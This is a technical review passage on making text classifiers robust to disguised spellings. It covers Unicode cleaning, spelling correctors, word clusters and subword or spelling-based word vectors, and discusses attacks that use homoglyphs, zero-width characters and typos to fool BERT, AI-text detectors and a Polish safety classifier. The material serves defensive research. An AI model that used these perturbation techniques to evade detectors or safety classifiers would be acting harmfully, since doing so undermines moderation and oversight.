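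Removing accents takes another step. The Unicode Consortium's comparison procedure splits "ê" into an "e" and a separate circumflex but keeps both, so "sharê" doesn't become "share". Bhalerao and colleagues gave "sharê" as an example of what UC repairs, but they described no step that drops accents. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which presents a detector of AI-written text, uses a cleaning program that replaces look-alikes listed in a hand-picked table, then splits off accents and deletes them, and finally removes invisible characters.

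A longer list of look-alikes isn't necessarily better. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), another study of AI-text detectors, compared the Unicode Consortium's full list with a smaller hand-picked table. The full list removed 98.0 percent of the substituted characters and the smaller table only 61.8 percent. Yet the full list failed to restore detection. It also made four of nine detectors wrongly flag more unaltered human writing as AI-generated, while the smaller table did this to none of them, probably because the full list also rewrites characters that nobody had tampered with.

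Basic cleaning can nevertheless make a large difference. In the same study, zero-width characters caused one detector to label 98.5 percent of human texts as AI-written, and cleaning brought the rate back to 1.0 percent. How effective a Unicode attack appears can therefore depend mainly on whether the researchers cleaned the text before testing.

### Text that isn't English

Mapping everything to ASCII damages text in other languages. The Russian word "сор", which means litter, consists entirely of letters with Latin look-alikes and turns into "cop". Most Russian words turn into a mixture of Latin and Cyrillic letters. Dropping accents turns the German "schön" (beautiful) into "schon" (already). Bhalerao and colleagues used only English posts, so they couldn't observe this damage, but Facebook's demotion of engagement bait also applied to many other languages.

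One way to reduce the damage is to replace look-alikes only in words that mix alphabets. The Unicode Consortium describes how to find these words by checking whether all their characters have at least one script in common. "Paypal" with a Cyrillic а fails the check, while the Cyrillic word "сор" passes and is left unchanged. But a disguise written wholly in Cyrillic also passes, as do decorative mathematical letters, which Unicode doesn't assign to any one script. Deliberate mixtures such as "Toys-Я-Us" also fail the check.

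Invisible characters can be necessary too. The one in the Facebook study, U+200C, is the zero-width non-joiner, which Persian and Malayalam spelling depend on. In a Unicode Consortium example, the same six Persian letters mean "a letter" with this character and "names of" without it. ACD as described would leave that word alone, because it removes only separators that alternate with letters. The program in *DeBERTa-ConPara* deletes every invisible formatting character, which would change the word's meaning.

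*Baszta* (2026), a safety classifier for Polish, comes with a more selective set of repairs. Its cleaning program replaces only Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes, leaving Polish letters such as "ł" unchanged. It also joins spaced-out letters, shortens repeated ones and reverses substitutions such as 3 for e, while protecting web addresses, email addresses and numbers. On 520 prompts, six kinds of alteration lowered the classifier's F1 score, averaged over its categories, from 0.496 to 0.405. Cleaning recovered 6.9 of the 9.1 points lost and completely undid the homoglyph attack. However, the same researchers wrote both the alterations and the repairs, and they noted that the result doesn't extend to an attacker who adapts to the repairs.

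Whether the training text is cleaned in the same way also matters. Bhalerao and colleagues applied their rules to both the training and the test posts. *DeBERTa-ConPara* reports that cleaning worked as a defense when applied only to incoming text, and that cleaning the training text as well removed the altered examples the model should have learned from. The Facebook classifiers trained mostly on ordinary posts, so their training data contained fewer such examples to remove. Cleaning both sets also meant that any side effects of the rules appeared in both.

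### Correcting words from their context

Neither rule repairs "plaese" or "lije". A spelling corrector can, but it has to choose among several words. Many of the 26 dictionary words one character away from "like" differ from it only in the third letter. A poster who hits j instead of k writes "lije", which is one substitution away from "like", "life", "line", "live" and "lime", and the spelling alone doesn't show which one was meant. If the slip produces a real word such as "lime", a corrector that looks only for unknown words misses the error.

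The simplest solution is to choose the most common candidate. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested this on questions with misspelled words, replacing each suspicious word with the most frequent vocabulary word within two edits. This restored 67.0 percent of the misspelled words. The program that picked out suspicious words also flagged intact ones, and the false-repair rate was 22 to 25 percent.

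People use the rest of the sentence to work out a misspelled word. In "lije and share this post", only "like" makes sense. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, put a neural network that uses context in a similar way in front of a classifier. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered collection of the letters in between. "Plaese" and "please" have the same representation, as do "sahre" and "share", so swapping letters inside a word doesn't change the network's input. "Adn" and "and" have different representations because their last letters differ.

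Bhalerao and colleagues calculated that if a program ignores letter order, 312,790 of the 466,551 words in an English dictionary become identical to at least one other. Keeping the first and last letters in place separates many of these, but not "form" and "from". Pruthi and colleagues' network therefore reads the sentence in both directions and predicts each original word from its letters and its neighbors. It learned to do this by restoring film reviews that a program had filled with typos.

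The network had a vocabulary of 10,000 words. When it didn't recognize a word, the researchers tried passing the word on unchanged, consulting a second network with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words, or substituting the neutral word "a". They then tested a BERT model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The attacker could insert, delete, swap or mistype one character inside a word, and tried each possible edit until the classification changed.

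| Treatment of unrecognized words | Words restored wrongly | Distinct results per 100 edits | BERT accuracy without attack | BERT accuracy after one edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No word recognizer | – | – | 90.3% | 45.8% |
| Pass on unchanged | 10.2% | 30.3 | 89.8% | 68.0% |
| Consult larger network | 6.9% | 14.7 | 89.3% | 73.0% |
| Substitute "a" | 10.6% | 11.3 | 88.3% | 75.0% |

The corrector that consulted the larger network produced the fewest wrong words, but the one that substituted "a" left BERT slightly more accurate under attack. Pruthi and colleagues attributed this to what they called sensitivity, the number of distinct results an attacker can obtain by editing a word in different ways. If a hundred edits give the classifier thirty different inputs, the attacker has thirty chances to fool it, but far fewer if most of the edits yield "a". Simply training BERT on altered reviews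 helped little. After one edit, its accuracy was 41.0 percent when the alterations in the training data were random and 47.0 percent when they were chosen to fool it.

Substituting "a" can lower accuracy even when nobody is attacking. On the task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, it lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered text from 89 to 84 percent, because the network replaced correctly spelled names. The substitution can also help people who post engagement bait. Unlike the writer of a film review, a poster who disguises "share" wants to hide the word from the classifier, and it stays hidden if the recognizer fails on "sharr" and substitutes "a".

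### One token for a cluster of spellings

A platform can also avoid choosing among the candidates. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) groups words with similar spellings into clusters and replaces every word in a cluster with its most frequent member. If "like" and "live" are in the same cluster, the platform doesn't need to decide which of them "lije" stands for.

They began with the 100,000 most frequent words in a large collection of American English and linked any two that could turn into the same typo. A typo here means one insertion, deletion, substitution or swap that leaves the first and last letters in place. For example, "at" and "aunt" are linked because both can become "aut".

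The simplest clustering puts all words that are connected, directly or through other words, into one cluster, so it merges words with different meanings. "Like" is linked to "live" through "lije", and "live" to "love" through "lve", so all three become the same token and "I like this" is indistinguishable from "I love this". This is a serious problem for a classifier that looks for requests for likes.

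Jones and colleagues therefore balanced two aims. Stability means that a word and its typos lead to as few different tokens as possible:

Stab = −Σ ρ(w) · |B(w)|,

where the sum runs over all words w in the vocabulary, ρ(w) is the word's frequency, and |B(w)| is the number of different tokens that the word and its typos can produce. Fidelity means that different words remain distinguishable:

Fid = −Σ ρ(w) · ‖v(w) − μ(w)‖²,

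where v(w) is the word's one-hot vector and μ(w) is the average of the one-hot vectors in its cluster, weighted by frequency. Starting with every word in its own cluster, the program repeatedly makes the merger that most improves γ · Fid + (1 − γ) · Stab, and stops when no merger improves it. The researchers set γ to 0.3, which gives stability more weight.

Under the fidelity formula, merging a rare word with a common one reduces fidelity only slightly. For two single words with frequencies a and b, the loss is 2ab/(a + b). If the words occur 20 and 10 times per 10,000 words, the loss is about 13.3 on that scale. If the second word occurs only 0.1 times, the loss is about 0.2. After such a merge, the classifier treats the shared token much like the common word, and makes mistakes mainly in the few sentences that contain the rare one.

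The program replaces each word outside its vocabulary with the cluster token of the most frequent word that could have produced it as a typo. If no word could have produced it, the program substitutes a general marker for unknown words. It never uses the rest of the sentence. It treats "adn" as a possible typo of "an" but not of "and", because the last letter of "and" has changed.

Jones and colleagues tested the method with BERT on six English tasks, including sentiment and paraphrase detection, against an attacker who could put one typo in every word. Under these rules, even "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 variants. But for most sentences, the method reduces the variants to so few token sequences that the researchers could test them all, and so guarantee the accuracy under attack instead of estimating it. The accuracies below are averages over the six tasks.

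| System | Unaltered text | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 86.2% | 6.6% |
| BERT with the word recognizer of Pruthi and colleagues | 78.2% | 35.3% |
| BERT with connected words in one cluster | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| BERT with balanced clusters | 76.1% | 71.3% |

The figures for the two cluster systems hold against every permitted combination of typos. Those for the other two come from a limited search for damaging typos, so a more thorough attacker could push them lower. The word recognizer did much worse here than in its own tests, probably in part because an attacker who alters every word also corrupts the context the recognizer relies on. The Facebook test also altered most words, so a context-based corrector would face a similar difficulty there.

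Clusters reduce accuracy on unaltered text by 10.1 percentage points, so they are worthwhile only if attacks are common. If a share p of texts is under attack, BERT alone is right in 86.2 − 79.6p percent of cases and BERT with balanced clusters in 76.1 − 4.8p percent. The two are equal when p is about 0.135, and below that the clusters cause more errors than they prevent. The same calculation for the word recognizer gives a threshold of about 0.22. Nobody has published the share for engagement bait, and it would probably rise if posters learned that altered spelling works.

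The loss also depends on which alterations the clusters must cover. Jones and colleagues built a second set of clusters for words whose inner letters are scrambled, as in "plaese" and "sahre". Only words with the same first letter, last letter and inner letters have to share a token, so these clusters are much smaller. Average accuracy with them was 81.4 percent on both unaltered and attacked text, while the same kind of scrambling reduced BERT alone to 15.7 percent.

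### Spellings that people chose

All these repairs treat unusual spelling as an error, even where the writer intended it. A rule that shortens repeated letters turns "pleeease" into "please" and removes the emphasis. If the rule allows no double letters, it also turns "good" into "god". A corrector that picks the most frequent word within two edits could turn "finna", a dialect word for "about to", into "find". The post on the screen doesn't change, because only the classifier receives the repaired text. But the classifier may make more mistakes on posts by people who write in dialect, and an average over all posts can hide this.

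*Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) describes other people who disguise words because they worry that TikTok's moderation system will suppress posts containing terms such as "lesbian" or "dead". Some write "le$bean" for "lesbian", or use the hashtag #alphabetmafia instead of #lgbtcommunity. Some also use such spellings so that only certain users will understand them. A table of look-alikes could turn the dollar sign into an s, and a spelling corrector could then change "lesbean" to "lesbian", but the program would have no information about why the writer disguised the word.

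Before describing their methods, Bhalerao and colleagues warned that some people alter text to escape surveillance or avoid removal from platforms. They wrote that they did not want to help governments or police target vulnerable groups, and they urged anyone using such repairs to examine the ethics of the application thoroughly before deploying it. The harm depends largely on whether the platform keeps the repaired text. Storing it makes disguised words searchable, while discarding it after computing a bait score reveals little about the writer. The repairs would miss some disguises, such as TikTok users' "yt" for "white" and "shrek's" for "sex", which neither a table of look-alikes nor a search for words one edit away would undo.

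## Word vectors built from fragments of words

A spelling corrector has to decide which word the writer meant. A classifier can avoid that decision if "sahre" gets a vector close to that of "share", because the average of the post's word vectors then hardly changes. FastText, Facebook's open-source program for making word vectors, partly achieves this by building each vector from fragments of the word. *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information* (Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method to handle rare words and languages with many word forms, such as Finnish, which has fifteen noun cases, so any help with misspellings was a side effect.

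### Adding up the fragments

FastText extends the skip-gram model. Its table has a row for each word in the vocabulary and also rows for character n-grams. A word's vector is the sum of its own row and the rows of its n-grams. With lengths 3 to 5, "banana" has eight n-grams:

| Length | n-grams of "banana" |
|---|---|
| 3 | ban, ana, nan |
| 4 | bana, anan, nana |
| 5 | banan, anana |

The n-gram "ana" occurs twice but counts once, so the vector for "banana" is the sum of nine rows. In practice, FastText also marks the beginning and end of each word, which adds six n-grams in this example, such as the start mark plus "ba". Its default n-gram lengths are 3 to 6 characters.

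During training, the model scores how well a word w and a possible neighbor o fit together:

s(w, o) = Σ z_g · u_o,

where the sum runs over every g in the set made up of w's n-grams and w itself, z_g is the row for g, and u_o is the neighbor's vector. In plain skip-gram, the sum has only one term, for the word itself.

Comparing each real neighbor with the whole vocabulary would take too long, so FastText draws five random words for each one. It then adjusts the rows to reduce

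ℓ(s(w, o)) + Σ ℓ(−s(w, n)), with ℓ(x) = log(1 + e^(−x)),

where o is the real neighbor and the sum runs over the random words n. A score of 2 adds 0.13 to this loss for the real neighbor but 2.13 for a random word. Added up over the whole training text, the losses give a total called L_FT.

Words share fragments, so every occurrence of "shared" or "sharing" also trains the vector for the fragment "shar", which then contributes to the vector of an unseen word such as "sharee". Sharing fragments helps most when examples are scarce. Bojanowski and colleagues compared the similarity of vectors for rare English words with human similarity ratings. FastText trained on 1 percent of Wikipedia reached a correlation of 0.45, while a version of word2vec trained on all of it reached 0.43. FastText had no advantage on a set of common English words.

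### A typo inside the stem

Bojanowski and colleagues measured each fragment's influence on a word's vector by leaving the fragment out and checking how much the vector's direction changed. In "starfish", the most influential fragments were "fish", "fish" with the end mark, and "star". In "kindness", they were "ness" with and without the end mark, and "kind". The most influential fragments are thus often stems and endings, which a typo can easily destroy. For example, "starfsih" keeps "star" but loses both versions of "fish".

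A short word such as "share", which is little more than a stem, has 14 fragments with the default lengths and the boundary marks. The misspelling "sharee" keeps 10 of them, but "sahre" keeps only "re" with the end mark, which also occurs in "fire" and "more".

A misspelling can keep most of a long word's fragments and still have a vector closer to other words than to the correct spelling. "Enviroment" retains 20 of the 38 fragments of "environment", but in fastText's official tutorial, *Word representations*, "environment" is only the eighth-closest word to it, behind words including "enviro", "environs" and "realclimate". The closest is "enviromental", which has the same spelling mistake. In the tutorial's other example, the correct spelling is the second-closest word to "accomodation", while a model that doesn't use fragments doesn't rank it among the ten closest.

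Misspellings that share a mistake were also grouped together in a study of 1.42 million comments on a Luxembourg news site. Lutgen, Plum and Purschke (2026), in *A Subword Embedding Approach for Variation Detection in Luxembourgish User Comments*, trained FastText on the comments and grouped words whose vectors and fragments were both similar. Many groups would be useful to a moderator, such as one with five spellings of "Zäit" (time), including the standard one. But "dad" and "wad", nonstandard spellings of "dat" (this) and "wat" (which), formed one group, and the two correct spellings formed another. The researchers suggested that such spelling habits have social meaning, which interests linguists, but this grouping would be a problem for a classifier that relies on "dad" being close to "dat".

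Fragments may be no better than a plain word table when the misspellings are common. Nguyen and Grieve (2020) tested both on spelling variants from Reddit and Twitter. Plain skip-gram did better on most of their tests, according to *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025), though FastText did better when characters were missing. Both handled lengthened words such as "sooorry" well. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, report the explanation that people use such spellings deliberately and in consistent contexts, so a model can learn their meaning from the neighboring words. A disguised spelling of "share" could get a good vector in the same way, but only if it appeared often enough in the training text.

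### A second loss for misspellings

Misspelling Oblivious Embeddings (MOE) adds direct training on misspellings to FastText. Edizel, Ferreira and colleagues at Facebook presented it in *Misspelling Oblivious Word Embeddings* (2019). They considered adding misspelled versions of every word to the training text, but this could have increased its size exponentially. Instead, they used a separate list of pairs, each consisting of a misspelling m and the correct word e.

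For each pair, the model computes a score from the fragments of the misspelling:

ŝ(m, e) = Σ z_g · v_e,

where the sum runs over the n-grams g of m, and v_e is the vector of the correct word. The spell-correction loss has the same form as FastText's:

L_SC = Σ [ℓ(ŝ(m, e)) + Σ ℓ(−ŝ(m, n))].

The outer sum runs over all pairs, and the inner one over random words n. Reducing L_SC moves the fragments of "sahre" toward "share" and away from the random words. The score leaves out any row that "sahre" has for itself, so training has to change the rows for fragments such as "ahr" instead of fitting the misspelling as a whole. Those changes can also help with misspellings that weren't on the list. The drawback is that moving a fragment such as "sah" toward "share" also changes the vectors for unrelated words that contain it, such as "Sahara".

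MOE minimizes a weighted combination of the two losses:

L_MOE = (1 − a) L_FT + a (|T| / |M|) L_SC.

Here T is the training text, |T| is its length in words, M is the list of pairs, and |M| is the number of pairs. The setting a, between 0 and 1, determines how much the misspellings count, and a = 0 gives ordinary FastText.

The factor |T| / |M| is necessary because both losses are totals. The text, from English Wikipedia, had 4,341,233,424 words, about 216 times the number of pairs, so without it L_FT would be far larger simply because it has more terms. Dividing the formula by |T| shows that MOE minimizes (1 − a) times the average loss per word of text plus a times the average loss per pair, so the meaning of a doesn't depend on the size of either dataset.

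### Twenty million typos from a search box

The list M contained 20,068,964 pairs. A program generated the misspellings based on errors people had made in Facebook's search box. Edizel and colleagues looked for searches that users had corrected by hand, such as "hello worjd" changed to "hello world". For each changed letter, they recorded the letter before and after the correction and up to three preceding characters. This example yields the change from j to l after "wor", after "or", after "r" and with no context. They also recorded letters that users had left alone, since people type most letters correctly.

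Counting these records gave the probability of each substitution in each context. The program then replaced each letter of every word in the vocabulary with one drawn according to these probabilities, usually the same letter. The number of misspellings generated for a word was the square root of the number of times it occurred in the text, so a word that occurred 10,000 times got 100 misspellings and one that occurred 100 times got ten. This gave common words more training examples without letting them dominate the training data.

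### What the tests found

Edizel and colleagues first tested whether the vectors still reflected meaning when words were misspelled. They took pairs of words that people had rated for similarity, misspelled both words, and compared the ratings with the distances between the vectors. They used three levels of misspelling, with one, two or three edits to an eight-letter word. At the lowest level, many shorter words stayed unchanged.

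On a set of mostly common words, MOE did better than FastText at the two higher levels of misspelling but worse at the lowest level and on correct spellings. On a set of rare words, MOE with a = 0.05 did better at every level and on correct spellings. These comparisons somewhat favor MOE, because its training list contained some of the test misspellings. For the first set, the list contained 75 percent of the test misspellings at the lowest level and 36 percent at the highest.

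The second test used analogies. Some were about meaning, such as "Athens is to Greece as Berlin is to Germany", and others about grammar, such as "banana is to bananas as cat is to cats". With correct spelling, MOE was worse than FastText on meaning and better on grammar. When the first two words were misspelled, both methods did worse, but MOE scored higher than FastText on meaning at low values of a, by 67 percent at a = 0.01. On grammar it scored higher at every value of a, by more than 80 percent at a = 0.75.

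A third test came closest to what a classifier needs. For 5,910 misspellings from Facebook, the team checked whether the correct word was among the misspelling's 5, 10, 50 or 100 nearest neighbors. MOE found the correct word more often than FastText and ranked it higher, and both results improved with larger values of a. About 69 percent of these misspellings were new to the model. In an example from Facebook AI (2019), "smallest" was among MOE's three nearest neighbors for "samallest" but not among FastText's six.

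The last test used the vectors in a neural network that labels each word in a sentence as a noun, verb or other part of speech. The table shows its F1 scores for several values of a. In the first three columns of scores, every word in the test sentences was misspelled, and the columns differ in how many training words were misspelled. The last column is for correct spelling in both training and testing.

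| Value of a | No training words misspelled | 10% misspelled | All misspelled | Correct spelling throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (FastText) | 30.47 | 65.70 | 79.71 | 94.33 |
| 0.05 | 28.52 | 68.92 | 81.17 | 94.25 |
| 0.5 | 29.19 | 66.76 | 80.43 | 94.27 |
| 0.95 | 32.40 | 62.29 | 75.28 | 93.09 |
| 0.99 | 32.57 | 61.36 | 73.36 | 90.91 |

With 10 percent of training words misspelled, MOE at a = 0.05 scored 3.2 points higher than FastText. Training the labeling network on those misspellings raised FastText's score by 35 points, about eleven times the gain from changing the vectors. Edizel and colleagues wrote that MOE always beat FastText when all test words were misspelled, but in their results FastText scored two points higher than MOE at a = 0.05 when the network was trained only on correct spelling.

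### The price of a higher setting

As a rises, misspellings move closer to their correct words, but the vectors contain less information about meaning. The model learns which words people use in similar ways only from L_FT, and raising a reduces the weight of L_FT, so scores on the analogies about meaning fell. At a = 0.99, the part-of-speech network lost 3.4 points on correctly spelled text. When its training sentences contained misspellings, it did worse than with FastText even on misspelled text.

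A bait classifier needs both kinds of information. It has to treat "sahre" like "share", but it also has to tell from the other words whether the post asks for shares or discusses share prices. In most of these tests, values between 0.01 and 0.1 brought some of the benefit with little downside. The best value for bait could be different, since the team did not test MOE on that task.

### Honest typos and deliberate disguises

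MOE was trained on accidental misspellings in search queries, but posters who disguise "share" can also alter the word deliberately in other ways. The error model, as Edizel and colleagues described it, replaces letters one for one. It has no rule for putting dots between letters, splitting a word with spaces or using a slash and a backslash as an A. Bhalerao and colleagues described MOE as a defense against common character substitutions and wrote that their own work handled eight further types of perturbation.

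If a poster replaces the a in "share" with the look-alike Cyrillic а, only two of the word's 14 fragments survive. The other twelve probably never occurred in the training text, but FastText still gives them vectors. To save memory, it uses a formula to assign all possible n-grams to two million numbered rows, so unrelated fragments can share one. The disguised word's vector is then largely a sum of rows that have nothing to do with "share". *Memory-Efficient FastText* (2025) replaces this scheme with an exact index, which avoids accidental sharing but can't supply information about fragments absent from the training text. Unicode Canonicalization handles look-alike letters more simply, by restoring the Latin letter first.

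MOE's loss would work with other pairs too. A platform could train MOE on disguises that people have used, such as the 600,000 altered forms that Le and colleagues collected. The platform would have to keep adding to the list as posters invented new disguises, and fragments learned from "sh@re" would be little help with "s.h.a.r.e".

### Later vectors for misspelled words

Another method from 2019 links a misspelling to its word through near-spellings that the two share. Sperduti and Moreo describe how Doval and colleagues formed these "bridge words" by deleting one letter at a time. For example, "share" and "sahre" both produce "shre" and "sare". Training the bridge words to predict the words that appear around either spelling moves the vectors for "share" and "sahre" closer together. Short words again cause trouble, because deleting a letter can produce a different real word, as when "share"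 becomes "hare".

LOVE, short for Learning Out-of-Vocabulary Embeddings, works with existing word vectors. Chen, Varoquaux and Suchanek (2022), in *Imputing Out-of-Vocabulary Embeddings with LOVE Makes Language Models Robust with Little Cost*, trained a small network to reproduce a word's vector from its spelling alone. During training, a program alters a word, for instance by swapping or dropping letters, and the network learns to give the altered form a vector close to the original's and far from those of other words. Some of these other words are chosen because they have similar spellings but different meanings, such as "dispelling" for "misspelling". Leaving them out lowered accuracy on film reviews from 81.4 to 78.6 percent.

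The network has about 6.5 million adjustable numbers, compared with over 900 million for FastText. It supplies vectors only for words that the existing model lacks or, with BERT, for words that the tokenizer would split into pieces. Vectors for other words stay the same, so LOVE largely avoids MOE's trade-off. However, it does not help when a typo produces another real word, such as "lime" for "like".

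Chen and colleagues tested it on film reviews with simulated errors of the kind that scanning software makes. The table shows the percentage of reviews that each system classified correctly as positive or negative.

| Typo probability | FastText | FastText with LOVE | BERT | BERT with LOVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 | 82.1 | 91.5 | 91.5 |
| 10% | 68.2 | 79.8 | 88.2 | 88.3 |
| 50% | 56.7 | 74.2 | 74.7 | 77.4 |
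| 90% | 60.3 | 67.2 | 60.1 | 63.3 |

FastText gained much more from LOVE than BERT did, and at the highest error rate, FastText with LOVE did better than BERT with or without it. An older method, replacing each misspelled word with the closest of 20,000 common words by edit distance, gave better results than LOVE on three of four tasks with typos. But it took 380 seconds to process 10,000 words, while LOVE took 0.9, a difference that matters to a platform that checks every post.

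Research has since turned to large language models, and Sperduti and Moreo attributed a lack of new methods for handling misspellings to the high cost of experimenting with such models. Some recent work again builds vectors from spelling. *Beyond Subtokens* (2026) uses a neural network to compute a word's vector from its characters, and uses that vector in place of the vectors for words or word pieces. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) keeps the usual word pieces but adds information about each piece's spelling to its learned vector, using up to 16 bytes, the units in which computers store characters.

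Even with better vectors for the pieces, the tokenizer can still split a misspelled word differently. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), which also builds the vectors of pieces from bytes, compared its model with an ordinary one on 110 pairs of prompts, each pair having one prompt with a typo and one without. Both models used the same tokenizer, so typos added the same number of extra pieces in both. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, found that changing one character disturbs the sequence of pieces far more than deleting a whole word. They also found that models varied widely in their robustness to altered characters, and that training a model on altered text can make it more robust to the kind of change in that text.

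## Word vectors built from spelling distance

"Sahre" is two edits away from "share", yet the two words have just one FastText fragment in common. Bhalerao and colleagues designed Continuous Word2Vec (CW2V) to use edit distance directly. It measures how closely a word's spelling resembles each word in a fixed index, and a small neural network turns these similarities into a vector. This works for any string of letters, including one absent from the training text.

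### Choosing the index words

The program first collects a vocabulary from the training text, 40,000 randomly chosen public Facebook posts cleaned with the two repair rules. This gave about 77,000 different words. The program then groups the words by spelling with hierarchical agglomerative clustering, which starts with every word in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until the desired number remains.

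The distance between two words is their edit distance divided by the length of the shorter one. "Like" and "lime" are 1/4 apart and "probable" and "provable" are 1/8 apart, so a changed letter counts for less in a long word. Bhalerao and colleagues didn't specify how they measured the distance between clusters of several words, although this choice affects which words end up in the same cluster.

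They set the number of clusters to 0.5 percent of the vocabulary, or about 385, and drew one word at random from each to serve as an index word. Jones and colleagues also clustered words by spelling, but they replaced each word with a token for its cluster. CW2V uses the clusters only to pick index words that cover many kinds of spelling.

The index words are drawn at random from clusters that average 200 words, so even an important word such as "like" probably isn't in the index. The vocabulary comes from real posts, so a surname or a misspelling is just as likely to be drawn.

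### The spelling vector

For each index word, the program computes a similarity that Bhalerao and colleagues called str_sim:

str_sim(a, b) = 2 · min(|a|, |b|) if a and b are identical,

str_sim(a, b) = min(|a|, |b|) / L(a, b) otherwise.

Here |a| is the number of letters in a, and L(a, b) is the edit distance. Identical words have an edit distance of zero, so a separate rule treats them as half an edit apart. A four-letter word therefore has a similarity of 8 to itself, 4 to a four-letter word one edit away, and 2 to a four-letter word two edits away.

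The list of a word's similarities to all the index words is its spelling vector. Suppose that the index contains only "like", "share", "please" and "comment":

| Word | like | share | please | comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| like | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| lime | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| lkie | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

The last column differs because "like" is six edits from "comment", while "lime" is five. "Lime" shares an m and an e with "comment", in the same order, but "like" shares only the e.

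The vectors for "like" and "lime" point in almost the same direction, with a cosine of about 0.98. This is useful if the poster meant "like" and hit the wrong key, as in the researchers' example "Plwase lime and sharr", but "lime" has the same vector when the post is about the fruit. "Lkie" is much more likely to be a disguised "like", yet its cosine with "like" is only 0.89 because swapping two letters counts as two edits.

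The two vectors also differ in length, which the cosine does not measure. The vector for "like" is 8.2 units long and the one for "lime" is 4.3. If the network preserved these lengths, a classifier that averages vectors would give the misspelled word about half the weight of the correct one.

Removing "like" from the index words eliminates this jump but creates other problems. With only the last three columns, "like" and "lkie" have the same spelling vector, which is ideal. But "lime" and "love" also share a vector, (1, 1, 0.8), although their meanings are unrelated.

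A small change in spelling can't change the vector much, because edit distance obeys the triangle inequality. If two words are one edit apart, their distances to any third word differ by at most one. An index word six edits from "like" is therefore five to seven edits from any one-letter typo of "like". If the typo still has four letters, its similarity to that index word is between 0.57 and 0.8, compared with 0.67 for "like". The same limit applies to real words that differ by one letter.

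Bhalerao and colleagues gave "probable" and "provable" as an example of two words that probably have identical spelling vectors. Their spelling vectors differ only if the b or the v brings one word closer to some index word. Otherwise, the network receives the same input for both, so training cannot give them different word vectors.

### Training on the neighbors' spellings

CW2V learns from neighboring words in the same way as skip-gram, but with spelling vectors in place of one-hot vectors. The network takes the spelling vector of a word in the text and predicts the spelling vector of a word near it. Its two steps are

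h = s(c) · E and ŝ = h · D,

where s(c) is the center word's spelling vector with 385 numbers, E is a matrix with 385 rows and 200 columns, and D is a matrix with 200 rows and 385 columns. Training adjusts E and D to bring the prediction ŝ closer to the neighbor's real spelling vector. The program can then compute the final vector of any word w as

v(w) = s(w) · E = Σ str_sim(w_i, w) · e_i,

where the sum runs over the index words w_i, and e_i is the row of E for w_i. In other words, each index word has a learned vector of 200 numbers, and every other word gets a weighted sum of these vectors. A word that resembles "share" more than the other index words gets more of the vector for "share".

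Ordinary word2vec is the special case in which every vocabulary word is an index word and the similarity is 1 for identical words and 0 for all others. In *Similarity encoding for learning with dirty categorical variables* (2018), Cerda, Varoquaux and Kégl had already generalized one-hot vectors this way for tables with inconsistent entries, such as "Pfizer Inc." and "Pfizer International LLC". They used the similarities directly to make predictions, without learning from neighboring words.

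The neighbors give CW2V its information about meaning, but training can't adjust one word's vector separately, as it can in word2vec. Unless "like" is an index word, any change to E that moves "like" toward "share" also moves "lime" and "bike", often by nearly as much.

The network also blurs the meanings of neighboring words, because it predicts their spellings. Bhalerao and colleagues didn't state which measure of error they minimized. With squared error, the best prediction for a word would be the average of its neighbors' spelling vectors, and the vector for a neighbor such as "post" would be similar to those for "host" and "most".

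Their account of how they handled very frequent words also seems to contain a slip. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, discarded each occurrence of a word with probability

1 − √(t / f),

where f is the word's share of the text and t is a threshold of around 0.00001. For a word that makes up 1 percent of the text, this discards about 97 percent of occurrences. The Facebook study gives the same formula as the probability of keeping a word. Taken literally, that would keep 97 percent of such a word's occurrences and none of a word whose frequency equals the threshold. The researchers wrote that they wanted to balance common and uncommon words, so they probably used the original rule and described it the wrong way round.

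### Less to store, more to compute

The matrix E has 385 × 200 = 77,000 numbers. FastText has two million rows for fragments, so it would need 400 million numbers for vectors of the same size, about 5,200 times as many. Bhalerao and colleagues calculated FastText's size as 200 · aⁿ, for an alphabet of a characters and fragments of up to n characters. With 26 letters and six-letter fragments, this formula gives about 62 billion, but it counts a separate row for every possible fragment.

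FastText actually learned fewer than 400 million numbers in the Facebook study. A seven-letter word has 22 fragments, many of which also occur in other words, so a vocabulary of 77,000 words probably left most of the two million rows unused. CW2V still learns far fewer numbers than FastText. It has to fit everything it learns about how the 77,000 words are used into one number per word, while a word2vec table would have 200 per word.

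CW2V is small, but it needs more computation than FastText. The standard algorithm for edit distance fills in a grid with one cell for each pair of letters, so comparing a five-letter word with a six-letter one takes 30 cells. Comparing a five-letter word with 385 index words of six letters takes about 11,600 cells, and multiplying the resulting spelling vector by E takes another 77,000 multiplications. For "share", FastText only adds up 15 rows of 200 numbers. A platform could store the CW2V vectors of common words, but it would have to compute a vector for each new disguised spelling.

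Choosing the index words also takes a lot of computation, though the program does it only once. A vocabulary of 77,000 words has almost three billion pairs, and the clustering may need the distance for each. The number of pairs grows with the square of the vocabulary size. *Memory-Efficient FastText* used a Chinese vocabulary of 30.1 million words. Half a percent of that would be about 150,000 index words, and the program would have to compare every new word with all of them. A platform with a larger vocabulary would therefore need to use a smaller percentage.

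### How far altered words move

Bhalerao and colleagues compared CW2V with FastText vectors of the same length, trained on the same posts. They altered 500 random words from the posts and 500 from an English dictionary, and measured the cosine distance between each word's vectors before and after. The table shows the average distance divided by the average distance between random words, so 0 means the vector hasn't moved and 1 means the altered word is as far from the original as a random word would be.

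| Vectors and words | Neighboring key | Transposition | Vowel changes | Random spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW2V, Facebook words | 0.015 | 0.175 | 0.045 | 0.502 |
| FastText, Facebook words | 0.230 | 0.351 | 0.172 | 0.320 |
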